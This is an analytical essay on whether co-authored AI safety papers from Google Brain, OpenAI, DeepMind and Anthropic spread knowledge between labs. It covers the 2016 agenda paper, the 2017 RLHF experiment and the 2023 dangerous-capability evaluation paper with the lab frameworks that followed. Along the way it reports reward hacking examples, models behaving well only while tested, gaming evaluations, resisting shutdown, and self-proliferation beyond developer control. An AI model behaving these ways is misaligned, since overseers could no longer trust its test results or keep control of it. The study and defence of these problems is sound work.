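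The robot can also hack its reward. If it earns a reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If its designer rewards it for using bleach, because good cleaning usually takes a lot of it, the robot may pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues listed ten preliminary defences. One was to plant a weakness that the agent could exploit but shouldn't, and stop the agent if it did. They warned that a capable enough agent might recognise the trap and cheat somewhere else.

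The paper contains many such proposals but no results from trying them. Much of the rest reviews published work. Where the text draws on the authors' earlier thinking, the sources it credits were already public. For example, the section on scalable oversight relies heavily on an essay one author had posted online, and a passage about training on varied data cites one author's published research on speech recognition. A reader at a company with no author on the paper could therefore learn as much from the text as a reader at Google or OpenAI.

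### What the acknowledgements add to the byline

The three Google Brain authors are Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, and a note marks Amodei and Olah as equal contributors. Jacob Steinhardt is at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley, so the byline links Google and OpenAI only through John Schulman, who is at OpenAI.

According to the acknowledgements, however, Christiano did a minority of his work on the paper as a contractor for Theiss Research and at OpenAI. He also signed *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, with Greg Brockman, the company's chief technology officer. If an analyst counted Christiano as an OpenAI author, the Columbia students' formula for institutions would give the paper the same score as the 2017 experiment.

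Amodei and colleagues also thank nine people for detailed feedback and suggestions, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. They thank another 20, including Brockman, for helpful discussions and comments. A footnote credits Greg Wayne, another DeepMind researcher, with one of the ideas for limiting side effects. DeepMind has no author on the paper, and the acknowledgments list names without affiliations, so a program that searched the paper for company names would not find DeepMind among the contributors.

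That footnote is the clearest sign in the paper that an idea moved from one lab's staff to another's. It is limited evidence of a spillover, because the idea went straight into a public document, but it is more specific than anything in the byline. Acknowledgements in general have an advantage here because authors usually thank people for something they did, even if only a conversation, and those people don't have to endorse the result. This fits Laudel's finding that about a third of collaborations receive only an acknowledgement.

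Acknowledgements are still weak evidence about how much anyone learned. A "helpful discussion" could have been an afternoon's argument or a remark over lunch. Authors may also thank well-known people partly to make the paper look more credible, a smaller version of the problem with honorary authorship. Acknowledgements also record help that readers gave to authors, rather than what the readers learned. Legg and Sutskever presumably saw the argument before it was public, but there is no sign that they received anything the published paper left out.

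### How the paper came about

Google and OpenAI both described the paper as a step towards more cooperation. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote that the discussion of AI risk had been too speculative and that Google was eager to keep collaborating with other research groups. OpenAI called the paper a cross-institutional collaboration led by Google Brain researchers and invited readers to propose further joint papers.

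Amodei explained his own motives twice in the following year. In an interview published by Conn (2016) as *Transcript* in August 2016, he described research on accidents as scattered across separate literatures, some of it out of date. He wanted to review it in one place and add an agenda for future work. He gave a more personal account to Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. He had learned from working on speech recognition that neural networks can be excellent in one setting and terrible in another. For example, a system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech did badly with British or Indian accents. He found the existing writing on AI safety too abstract to act on, while machine learning researchers tended to associate the subject with fears of malevolent machines. He said the six authors had all thought about the problem and decided to write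 their ideas down together.

Anthropic's co-founders, including Amodei and Olah, gave a less tidy account of the paper's origins in a recorded conversation years later. Amodei joked that he had started the paper to put off another project. Another speaker, apparently Olah, called it almost "a kind of political project". Many researchers didn't take safety seriously, so the aim was to collect problems people would accept as reasonable and find credible authors at different institutions. The same speaker remembered talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publication.

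These accounts are compatible, but if the last one is right and the organisers sought authors from several institutions in order to persuade people, the presence of both Google and OpenAI on the byline is weaker evidence that the two companies were already exchanging research. The authors probably discussed the substance, since the text draws on work by more than one of them. But Schulman is the only author whose affiliation makes this a cross-lab paper, and when Amodei listed his co-authors in the two interviews, he didn't say what Schulman had contributed.

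The authors also had connections that their affiliations don't show. Holden Karnofsky (2016) of the Open Philanthropy Project, which funded AI safety research, wrote in a blog post with the same title as the paper that four of them were friends and technical advisers of his organisation. Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, an interview with two of the company's founders, includes the paper among the safety work that members of their team had done together at earlier employers. The group seems more like a circle of people who already knew each other than two companies that had agreed to cooperate.

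### Whether these were the right problems

The paper got a warm reception. Amodei told Conn that even prominent sceptics of long-term AI risk had praised it. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called it a milestone, but she wasn't a detached judge, as she is one of the nine people thanked for detailed feedback. However, a popular list of problems improves a lab's work only if the problems resemble those that occur in practice.

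*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compared three of the 2016 paper's five problems with real failures and found that the technical descriptions left out important causes. Under safe exploration, it discussed the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The software had not identified a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and the operator was distracted by a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and US safety investigators blamed the company's inadequate safety culture.

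Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight was a cancer-treatment adviser built on IBM's Watson, in which a Texas hospital had invested $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the system learned from medical guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to help, and it couldn't adapt when a new drug changed lung cancer treatment based on results from very few patients. Their example for side effects was a lawsuit over Netflix's exposure of private viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations. The company gained from the practice that harmed its customers. The 2016 definition of an accident assumes that the designer didn't want the harmful result, so it poorly fits a company that knows about a harm and accepts it.

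Part of this criticism is about scope. Amodei and colleagues said they were writing only about accidents, and listed privacy, fairness, misuse and policy as related subjects that also needed work. They also wrote that their proposals for side effects would not replace extensive testing. Raji and Dobbe chose a few cases to fit three of the problems, which can't show how often the list fails. They left out distributional shift, which may best describe the technical failure in the Uber crash and in a fatal Tesla crash where the software couldn't tell a white truck from the sky. The Watson case seems to support the 2016 paper as much as it counts against it, because the section on scalable oversight describes the danger of replacing the real objective with a substitute that is easier to measure.

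The point about organisations is harder to answer. A better reward function would not have made Uber's managers review their operators, and none of the five problems covers a company that has a safeguard and doesn't use it. The speaker who called the paper a political project conceded something similar in hindsight, telling Anthropic's other founders that these were "not really the right problems" but that the paper had mattered for building consensus. If several labs take their research agenda from the same list, they may also neglect the same problems.

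### Who took the problems up

In its announcement on the day the paper came out, OpenAI said that some of the problems were already being added to OpenAI Gym, its toolkit for testing reinforcement learning. Publication can't have caused this, although discussion of the drafts might have. Amodei moved to OpenAI within weeks, and by August he had told Conn that he planned to follow the agenda with papers on real systems and to keep collaborating with Google.

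A year later, Wiblin asked Amodei whether OpenAI had made noticeable progress on the problems. Amodei cited the 2017 experiment with DeepMind, which Legg co-authored, and connected it to reward hacking and scalable oversight. He also described an agent that OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing game. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle through the same targets indefinitely without finishing the race. Amodei called this reward hacking, the term used in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety."

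OpenAI did take up the agenda, according to Amodei, who had co-written the paper. But he had brought his interests with him when he changed jobs, and Christiano, the only other member of OpenAI's safety team in July 2017, was also a co-author. Amodei said many of their colleagues still doubted whether useful safety work was possible yet. The paper may have helped the two of them make their case inside the company, but they would probably have worked on these problems without it.

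DeepMind is a more interesting test because it had no author on the 2016 paper. Besides the joint experiment, its researchers released *AI Safety Gridworlds* in 2017, a set of small test environments for problems including side effects and distributional shift. Raji and Dobbe borrow one of its scenarios in their discussion of the Uber crash. Three of the eight *Gridworlds* authors (Legg, Krakovna and Laurent Orseau) are among the nine people whom Amodei and colleagues thanked for detailed feedback. The acknowledgements would have been a better guide than the byline to which labs would work on these problems.

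Even this doesn't show that the paper caused DeepMind's work. DeepMind already had researchers interested in safety, and OpenAI's announcement cited a recent paper they had written with the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. People already working on a subject are natural choices to comment on a draft. Legg and Orseau's existing interest in the problems may explain both why they were thanked in 2016 and why they published in 2017.

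The 2016 paper is therefore good evidence that some researchers at Google, OpenAI and DeepMind were in contact and agreed on what to study, but poor evidence that one company's private knowledge improved another's work. It probably made safety research more respectable and gave people common names for the problems, but anyone who read it could benefit in those ways. Agreeing on a list of open problems also required little sacrifice at a time when the labs published freely, and the authors thanked Google Brain for encouraging them to publish.

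## Learning from human preferences (2017), a joint OpenAI and DeepMind experiment

Running an experiment together usually takes more contact than agreeing on a list of problems, because researchers have to write the code, collect the data and work out why the first attempts fail. A year after the agenda paper, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which they trained AI systems to play video games and control simulated robots using people's judgements of how the systems behaved. Researchers now call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and AI companies use it to train chatbots, so it is possible to check whether both labs went on to use what they had developed together.

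### How the method works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent earns reward according to a formula a programmer has written. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a good formula, even though most people would recognise success. OpenAI staff spent two hours writing a reward formula that made a simulated robot do a backflip. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), admits that the result was a lot less elegant than the backflip the robot learned from human feedback.

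Christiano and colleagues replaced the formula with a second neural network, the reward model, which learns to predict what people like. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in the game or simulation, at first more or less at random.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chooses the better one or calls it a tie. If the person can't compare them, the system discards the pair.
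3. The reward model adjusts its scores to fit all the choices so far.
4. The agent learns by trial and error to earn as much predicted reward as it can, which produces new behaviour to compare.

The reward model scores every moment of a clip. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the total scores of the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

$$P(\text{1 preferred}) = \frac{\exp(r_1)}{\exp(r_1) + \exp(r_2)}.$$

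Suppose a clip in which the robot nearly lands a backflip has a total score of 2, and a clip in which it falls over has a total score of 1. The predicted probability that the person chooses the first clip is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person chooses the first clip and 1.31 if they choose the second, so a less expected choice changes the scores more. Only the difference between the totals affects the prediction, as with Elo ratings in chess, so totals of 12 and 11 would give the same probability.

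People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time. This assumption lowers the 0.73 in the example to 0.71. They usually trained three reward models at once and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the three disagreed most.

### What the experiment found

The first tests used eight simulated robot tasks. With 700 human comparisons, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the real reward formula. Christiano and colleagues also used a simulated judge that always chose the clip with the higher score under the hidden formula. With 1,400 of its choices, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the formula itself. Human choices ranged from half as efficient as the simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was one task where human choices worked better, and there the instructions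 asked people to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot was standing upright.

Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human feedback did better than those trained on the game's score, because agents rarely overtake another car by chance and people rewarded any progress towards doing so. But in Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In Breakout and Space Invaders, even agents trained on the simulated judge's choices never matched those trained on the real score.

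The human feedback took little time or money. Experiments with real people required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated costs of about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the US minimum wage.

The evidence from human feedback was fairly thin. Each such result came from a single run, and an author gave the feedback for two of the robot tasks because time was short. The authors also judged the backflip and the other new behaviours. A reader in 2017 therefore had less reason to be confident in the method than the videos suggested, although none of this makes it look doubtful in hindsight.

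The experiment showed that people had to keep giving feedback as the agent changed, a finding that was important for later systems. When they gave all their feedback at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to exploit gaps in the reward model. In Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies.

### Who did what

The byline lists Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind. The first version gives no affiliation for the remaining author, Tom Brown. The conference version lists him at Google Brain, with a note that he did the work while at OpenAI. A database that ignored the note would credit Google with OpenAI's work. The network weight calculated earlier had to exclude him.

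Both companies' announcements describe a collaboration. DeepMind's, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), names the same six people, three from each company. The paper thanks both companies for "supporting and encouraging this collaboration", so the project probably had more institutional support than one between friends would need. But nobody published a list of who wrote the code, designed the tests or managed the contractors who gave the feedback.

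Later recollections suggest that the project began at OpenAI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) wrote that he had first posted on the topic in 2015 and thought it would be a worthwhile project when he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered using only simulated feedback, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. His short history of the work mentions DeepMind only as the company a colleague later joined. But he was describing his own involvement, so the omission doesn't show that DeepMind contributed little.

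Leike had already co-written a related 2016 workshop paper, which the 2017 paper cites, on agents that incur a penalty each time they observe their reward. He is the second author of the 2017 paper, a position that in machine learning often goes to someone who did a large share of the work. Most likely, Christiano led the project and Leike was his main partner at DeepMind.

In the interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike said the two labs had only just started collaborating on technical safety and were already doing follow-up work. He hoped they would work together more closely.

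### The 2018 follow-up

The follow-up paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), is good evidence that the contact between the labs lasted. It had six authors, four at DeepMind (Borja Ibarz, Leike, Tobias Pohlen and Legg) and two at OpenAI (Geoffrey Irving and Amodei). Three of them had also co-written the first paper, but this time the first two authors were both at DeepMind.

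In some games, an agent acting at random almost never does anything useful, so under the original method people have to choose between equally bad clips, and the agent learns very little from their choices. To fix this, Ibarz and colleagues had the agent first imitate recordings of an expert player, then improve through comparisons. They tested this on nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons each, most of them from a simulated judge.

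Combining comparisons with recordings beat imitation alone in seven games and reached superhuman scores in two. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons without recordings led to no progress. Adding recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level. But feedback from real people worked clearly worse than feedback from the simulated judge in three games, partly because people tried to steer the agent by rewarding movement in directions that looked promising, and the agent sometimes got stuck repeating that movement.

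Ibarz and colleagues combined the 2017 method with an imitation technique from other DeepMind researchers and reused the expert recordings from that work. Two of the technique's inventors, Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, had read drafts of the 2017 paper, so knowledge of the project had spread within DeepMind beyond its three authors there. In the terms of the Alder and Birch example, DeepMind's authors had at least taken what they learned back to colleagues, who helped turn it into something new.

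It is harder to say what OpenAI learned in return. Irving and Amodei presumably saw the results early, but by then OpenAI's work on human feedback was moving from games to language.

### From Atari to chatbots

In mid-2017 Christiano built a prototype with a language model, with help from his colleague Alec Radford, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time and started a larger team in 2018. The team completed its first language project in 2019, with people comparing pieces of text instead of video clips. A follow-up on summarising text appeared in 2020 and, in Christiano's view, made the method seem ready for products. Other staff then used it to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, to follow users' instructions. The company released ChatGPT later that year.

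DeepMind also kept working on the method. According to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike spent four years there on human feedback and recursive reward modelling, an extension in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems. In September 2022 DeepMind presented Sparrow, a research chatbot trained on people's preferences between answers and their judgements of whether an answer broke a rule.

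The collaboration of 2017 and 2018 may have helped DeepMind build Sparrow, but Sparrow would probably have been possible without it. Irving, one of Sparrow's authors, had led the team that adapted the method to language before he moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, so DeepMind could have acquired the relevant skills by hiring him. It could also have learned a lot from OpenAI's published papers on summarisation and InstructGPT.

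Leike had joined OpenAI in early 2021 and taken over the team that Christiano was leaving. Both men co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. They had represented rival labs on the 2017 paper, but this one would not be counted as a cross-lab paper.

Anthropic did not exist in 2017 and got the method through staff who left OpenAI to found it. Amodei and Brown co-wrote the company's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The training process included weekly updates with fresh human feedback, which fits the lesson from Pong that people need to keep judging as the system changes. Amodei and Brown could easily have brought that lesson from OpenAI, though anyone could also have read it in the 2017 paper.

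### What the collaboration added to publication

A joint paper can spread knowledge through collaboration, when its authors learn things from each other that aren't in the text, and through publication, when other people read it. In the pool model, publication lets every lab borrow more from the authors' research, while collaboration raises only the weights between the labs that worked together. Other labs could have learned most of the 2017 paper's method by reading it.

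Much of the idea was public before the project began. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they followed the same basic approach as two earlier papers by Riad Akrour and co-authors, and that their main contribution was making it work with large neural networks and harder tasks. Christiano also told TIME that researchers, especially in robotics, had already studied how to learn people's goals in simpler settings. The paper then made public the formula, the training settings and the instructions given to the contractors.

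Outsiders used this information fairly quickly. Yung (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017) presented the paper at a Cambridge engineering seminar in November 2017, five months after it came out. By April 2019, *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) had criticised the method for requiring thousands of labels and constant supervision, and had proposed an alternative. That paper had no authors from OpenAI or DeepMind.

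DeepMind's authors must still have had some advantages over these readers. They knew the results months earlier, and they could ask Christiano why a training run had failed. Leike later recalled thinking they probably wouldn't get the method working well in the time they had, so there was likely much trial and error to learn from.

Ibarz and colleagues published some of that experience, so readers at any company could learn from it for free. They reported that they had stopped choosing clips by disagreement between reward models because it slowed training and worked no better than choosing at random. They also listed several other ideas that had failed.

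The pattern of adoption gives some support to the view that first-hand experience mattered. In the comments on Christiano's 2023 post, one reader argued that before ChatGPT the only capabilities-focused lab besides OpenAI to have set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which had many of the same employees. DeepMind had also used RLHF by then, in Sparrow, but it had taken part in the first experiments and had hired Irving. All three labs therefore had people who had worked on the method themselves. Another commenter said that Google's LaMDA chatbot, as of early 2022, had been trained without RLHF. If so, Google did not use the method for LaMDA even though it owned DeepMind, which had helped develop it.

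But other companies may have seen little reason to adopt RLHF before ChatGPT became popular. Meta, which had no author on either paper, used it for the chat version of Llama 2 in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release. Meta may have hired people who knew the method, but it didn't need to take part in the original experiments. If working with OpenAI gave DeepMind an advantage, it was probably a head start of a few years at most, and DeepMind spent much of that time on research rather than products.

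### A safety method that improved products

Both papers presented human feedback as a step towards AI systems that pursue the goals people actually have. But the method can also make models more capable. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reported that the training improved performance on almost all of Anthropic's language tests and was compatible with specialised skills such as programming. A rival that learned the method could therefore make its model safer and also compete harder for the same customers.

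People disagree about how much the method was worth commercially. The reader who commented on the adoption of RLHF thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of investment, and attributed most of its success to human feedback. Christiano replied that ChatGPT became popular mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He thought training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. The reader later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023 and, he believed, had been trained without RLHF. But he was relying on another person's guess, and others thought Microsoft had just trained it badly.

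Both sides agreed that the method made models more useful, but disagreed about how much and whether something simpler would have worked. Christiano also said that OpenAI had worked on it before it mattered much commercially. That probably made it easier to share. In 2017 DeepMind and OpenAI published a method for training AI to do backflips and play Atari games, and neither had a chatbot business. Their openness then is weak evidence that either would share a safety method it already knew to be valuable in a product.

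## "Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) and what the labs did afterwards

By 2023 the two labs behind the human feedback experiments were competing to sell chatbots and had more reason to keep their methods private. Staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic still co-authored a position paper that May. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) urged developers to test whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, and to use the results when deciding how to train, release and protect it. Within a year, all three companies had published policies that worked roughly this way.

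The companies might have written much the same policies without the paper, because other researchers and several governments were promoting similar ideas in the same months.

### Two kinds of test and nine capabilities

Shevlane and colleagues defined extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable damage to the political order, such as a war between states. They proposed dangerous capability evaluations, which check whether a model could do serious harm, for example in a cyber-attack. They also proposed alignment evaluations, which check whether the model tends to use its abilities harmfully, for example by resisting shutdown. They expected alignment evaluations to be harder to build, because a model that behaves well in an artificial test may behave differently when it has a real chance to gain influence.

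The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities and describes the list as incomplete:

- Cyber-offence: finding weaknesses in computer systems and exploiting them.
- Deception: making people believe false things and keeping a lie consistent.
- Persuasion and manipulation: changing people's beliefs, or getting them to do things they otherwise wouldn't.
- Political strategy: planning how to gain and use political influence.
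- Weapons acquisition: getting hold of weapons or helping someone build them, including biological ones.
- Long-horizon planning: making plans with many steps and adapting them when something goes wrong.
- AI development: building AI systems with dangerous capabilities, or making the people who build them much more productive.
- Situational awareness: knowing that it is a model, and telling whether it is in training, under test or in real use.
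- Self-proliferation: escaping its developer's control, earning money and running copies of itself on other computers.

Under the proposal, developers would then use the results to make decisions about training, release, disclosure and security. Suppose that Alder, the invented lab from earlier, tests a model halfway through training and finds that it can break into banking software. Alder would pause training while it worked out where the ability came from, and might then change the training data or settle for a smaller model. If it still wanted to release the model, it would start with a few users and keep testing, since users often find abilities that the developer missed. It would report the result to regulators, outside researchers or other developers. It would also guard the model's files more closely, because a thief could use the model without Alder's safeguards.

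Shevlane and colleagues expected tests to miss some risks. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to reason step by step, so early tests could have badly understated its abilities. A model might also deliberately behave well during a test. A developer could also train a model to pass the tests without making it any safer, which Shevlane and colleagues compared to the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

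### What rivals should tell each other

Shevlane and colleagues worried that sharing test results could speed up a race between companies, because the results also reveal information about a company's next product. Dangerous capabilities often rise with general ability, so a company that learns a rival's unreleased model did unusually well on a hacking test can guess that a strong product is coming. It may conclude that it is falling behind and cut back on safety to catch up, for example by rushing out its own model with less testing.

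The paper sketches a possible rule to limit this problem. Developers would promptly tell each other about unexpected or important alignment problems. They would normally describe the model's training only in outline, but give more detail if a particular training method seemed to be the cause. For dangerous capabilities, a developer would report only that a model had passed certain thresholds, set high enough to reveal little, and would withhold further details until release.

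This rule fits the expectation that labs will share safety knowledge when they lose little by doing so, since a warning about a faulty training method reveals less about a lab's next product than a detailed capability score does.

Shevlane and colleagues were also cautious about elicitation techniques, which bring out a model's hidden abilities through careful prompting or extra training. They advised testers to take care when sharing these techniques, especially ones that had required expert knowledge or long experimentation, because a criminal could use them on a similar model. In the earlier example, Ana taught Ben a technique of this kind. Such techniques are probably among the most useful things one lab's testers could learn from another's, and the paper adds a safety reason to the commercial reasons for keeping them private. Two testing teams that trusted each other could still exchange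 them, but publications would probably contain little evidence of it.

Anthropic, one of the three companies, soon made a promise that resembled the paper's rule. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), it said that once its models reached a higher level of risk, it would take part in a process for disclosing vulnerabilities and incidents to other labs. The process would cover adversarial testing results, threats to national security and threats from self-copying models, subject to security and legal limits. The promise was more about sharing capability results than alignment problems, so if Anthropic took the idea from the paper, it changed the emphasis.

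### The byline and a workshop in February 2023

The paper has 21 authors. Ten worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI (Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo), one at Anthropic (Jack Clark, a co-founder), and the other eight at universities and non-profits. Of the 210 possible pairs of authors, 32 link rival labs, and 20 of those link Google DeepMind to OpenAI. The first and last authors were both at Google DeepMind, which suggests that its staff led the work and that the three authors from rival labs had smaller roles.

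Paul Christiano, one of the outside authors, had led the human feedback work at OpenAI. By 2023 he was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became an independent organisation called METR.

The acknowledgements are better evidence of contact than the byline. They include thanks to the participants in two events in February 2023, an online discussion of the paper's topic and a one-day workshop on dangerous capability evaluations. Leung, an OpenAI employee, organised the workshop with Steven Adler and Anne le Roux, whose employers aren't listed there. The workshop took place three months before the paper came out, and authors who mostly worked for a rival found it useful enough to credit.

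The workshop makes it likely that people from different labs worked through the subject together, and fairly likely that some of them learned something. Both are steps in the chain from a signature to a better product. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, so anything its staff told the workshop about testing that model would have been news to a competitor. But the acknowledgements don't record who attended or what they discussed, so OpenAI's staff may have said nothing about GPT-4. As in 2016, the thanks also don't show what anyone learned in return.

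The paper also thanks 22 people by name for comments and discussions, including Beth Barnes, who ran ARC Evals, and Victoria Krakovna and Greg Wayne of DeepMind, who had both helped with the 2016 agenda paper. As in 2016, much of the contact seems to have been among people who already knew each other. Leung and Christiano later joined government AI institutes and brought some of those connections with them.

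### Comparing the frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a lab's published policy that ties safeguards to the capabilities its models reach. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, and committed Anthropic to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

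"Model evaluation for extreme risks" suggested testing at regular intervals during training. Anthropic later chose to test each time effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method, grew by a factor of four. It designed the tests to give a warning at a sixth of the level at which it expected real danger. If the danger began at 600 units, the warning should come at 100. A model that passed its test at 99 units would face the next one at 396, well below 600. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large it should be.

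OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The table shows which of the nine capabilities each framework covered in its first version and in a later one. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the later versions are those in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), which compares 12 companies' policies. "Yes" means that a threshold or risk category in the framework covers the capability. "Partly" means that the capability is only one element of a broader category, or that the company listed it as a guess about future thresholds.

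| Capability in the 2023 paper | Anthropic, Sept 2023 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, Dec 2023 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Google DeepMind, Sept 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deception | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Persuasion and manipulation | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Political strategy | No | No | No | No | No | No |
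| Weapons acquisition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long-horizon planning | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI development | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Situational awareness | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Self-proliferation | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Some of these entries are matters of judgement. For instance, almost any autonomous attack involves long-horizon planning, so a framework can depend on it without naming it. "Weapons acquisition" is also broader than anything in the frameworks, which mostly concern biological and chemical weapons.

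The first versions all cover cyber-attacks, weapons, AI development and self-proliferation, if we count Anthropic's guess that autonomous AI research would belong to a later safety level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), an earlier edition of the comparison, identified the same four areas. If the companies had chosen at random from the list of nine, with Anthropic and Google DeepMind taking four each and OpenAI five, the chance that all three would include the same four would be 1/126 × 5/126, or about 1 in 3,200.

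The companies agreed on the capabilities that people were already worried about, so their agreement is not an accident, but it isn't good evidence of the paper's influence either. None of the first versions had a category for deception, political strategy, long-horizon planning or situational awareness. These are the less obvious items on the paper's list, which a company would be less likely to include without having read the paper or something similar.

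A shared damage figure is slightly better evidence of influence. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" measured extreme harm partly in hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic used the same figure four months later in its definition of a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's first framework used it too. Nothing about AI makes that figure the natural choice, so somebody probably copied it. But all three might have taken it from an earlier source, and Anthropic's threshold for deaths was in the thousands, while the paper's was in the tens of thousands.

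### Other reasons to write the same policy

Testing for dangerous capabilities began before the paper. Shevlane and colleagues reported that ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. OpenAI and its outside testers had checked whether GPT-4 could help with cyber-attacks or buy certain chemicals. Three of the four capabilities common to the first frameworks were therefore already being tested for at one or more labs.

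ARC Evals also has a stronger claim than the paper to have inspired Anthropic's policy. Anthropic wrote that its commitments followed the spirit of a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and of government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US. Its announcement of the policy credited ARC Evals with originating that broader framework. Christiano was already advising Anthropic through his own organisation, so his name on the 2023 paper doesn't show that the paper was the link between the labs.

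This resembles the view that an outside organiser is mainly responsible for joint papers. An evaluator that tests one company's model and then another's can carry methods between them, even if the two companies never speak. ARC Evals may have tested Claude better because of what it had learned from testing GPT-4. That would be a spillover from OpenAI to Anthropic, even without any co-authorship between them.

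Governments were also pressing for such policies. Anthropic noted that many of its initial safeguards overlapped with voluntary commitments it and other companies had made at the White House in July 2023. The UK held an international summit on AI safety that November, a month before OpenAI's framework appeared. Google DeepMind published its own framework just before a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to evaluate their models for severe risks.

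When Anthropic announced the 2026 version of its policy, it claimed that the policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones "within a few months" (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's came three months later and Google DeepMind's eight, so the timing fits OpenAI better. Anthropic has an interest in making this claim, since it partly meant its policy to start a "race to the top" among developers. But the claim is plausible, and if it's true, the labs learned from a published document and did not need a joint paper.

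METR's comparison of 12 companies allows a rough version of the control that Jaffe and colleagues used for patents. Nine had no author on the 2023 paper: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. Eight of these nine cover biological or chemical weapons and seven cover cyber-attacks, although they should look different from the three companies that had authors if the paper had mattered a lot.

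Automated AI research shows a larger difference. All three companies with authors on the paper cover it, but only three of the other nine do (Amazon, Magic and Microsoft). The gap could easily be luck, because if six of the 12 companies had covered the topic at random, all three with authors would have been among them about 9 percent of the time. Those three are also among the companies most likely to automate AI research soon, which is a good reason to have a policy on it. The comparison group also had some involvement in the paper, since Eric Horvitz of Microsoft commented on it.

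The nine other companies published their policies after Seoul, which suggests that the summit commitments influenced them more than a paper from the previous year. Even the commitments had limited force. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six of the 20 signatories as having no published framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published related documents that METR did not count.

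Laws have since made the comparison less informative. California now requires large developers to publish a framework covering how they set and assess thresholds, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to define risk levels in terms of capabilities. Similarities between frameworks written under these rules may reflect only shared legal duties. The frameworks from 2023 and 2024 are more useful evidence because the companies wrote them voluntarily.

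### How the frameworks grew apart

The frameworks agree much less in the later columns of the table than in the first ones. Only weapons and AI development still have a clear place in all three. Self-proliferation, which ARC Evals had specialised in testing, is no longer a separate category in any of them. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint" that leads to further testing, after deciding that the abilities it had first worried about did not require stronger safeguards. OpenAI still lists autonomous replication as a subject for research, but without thresholds.

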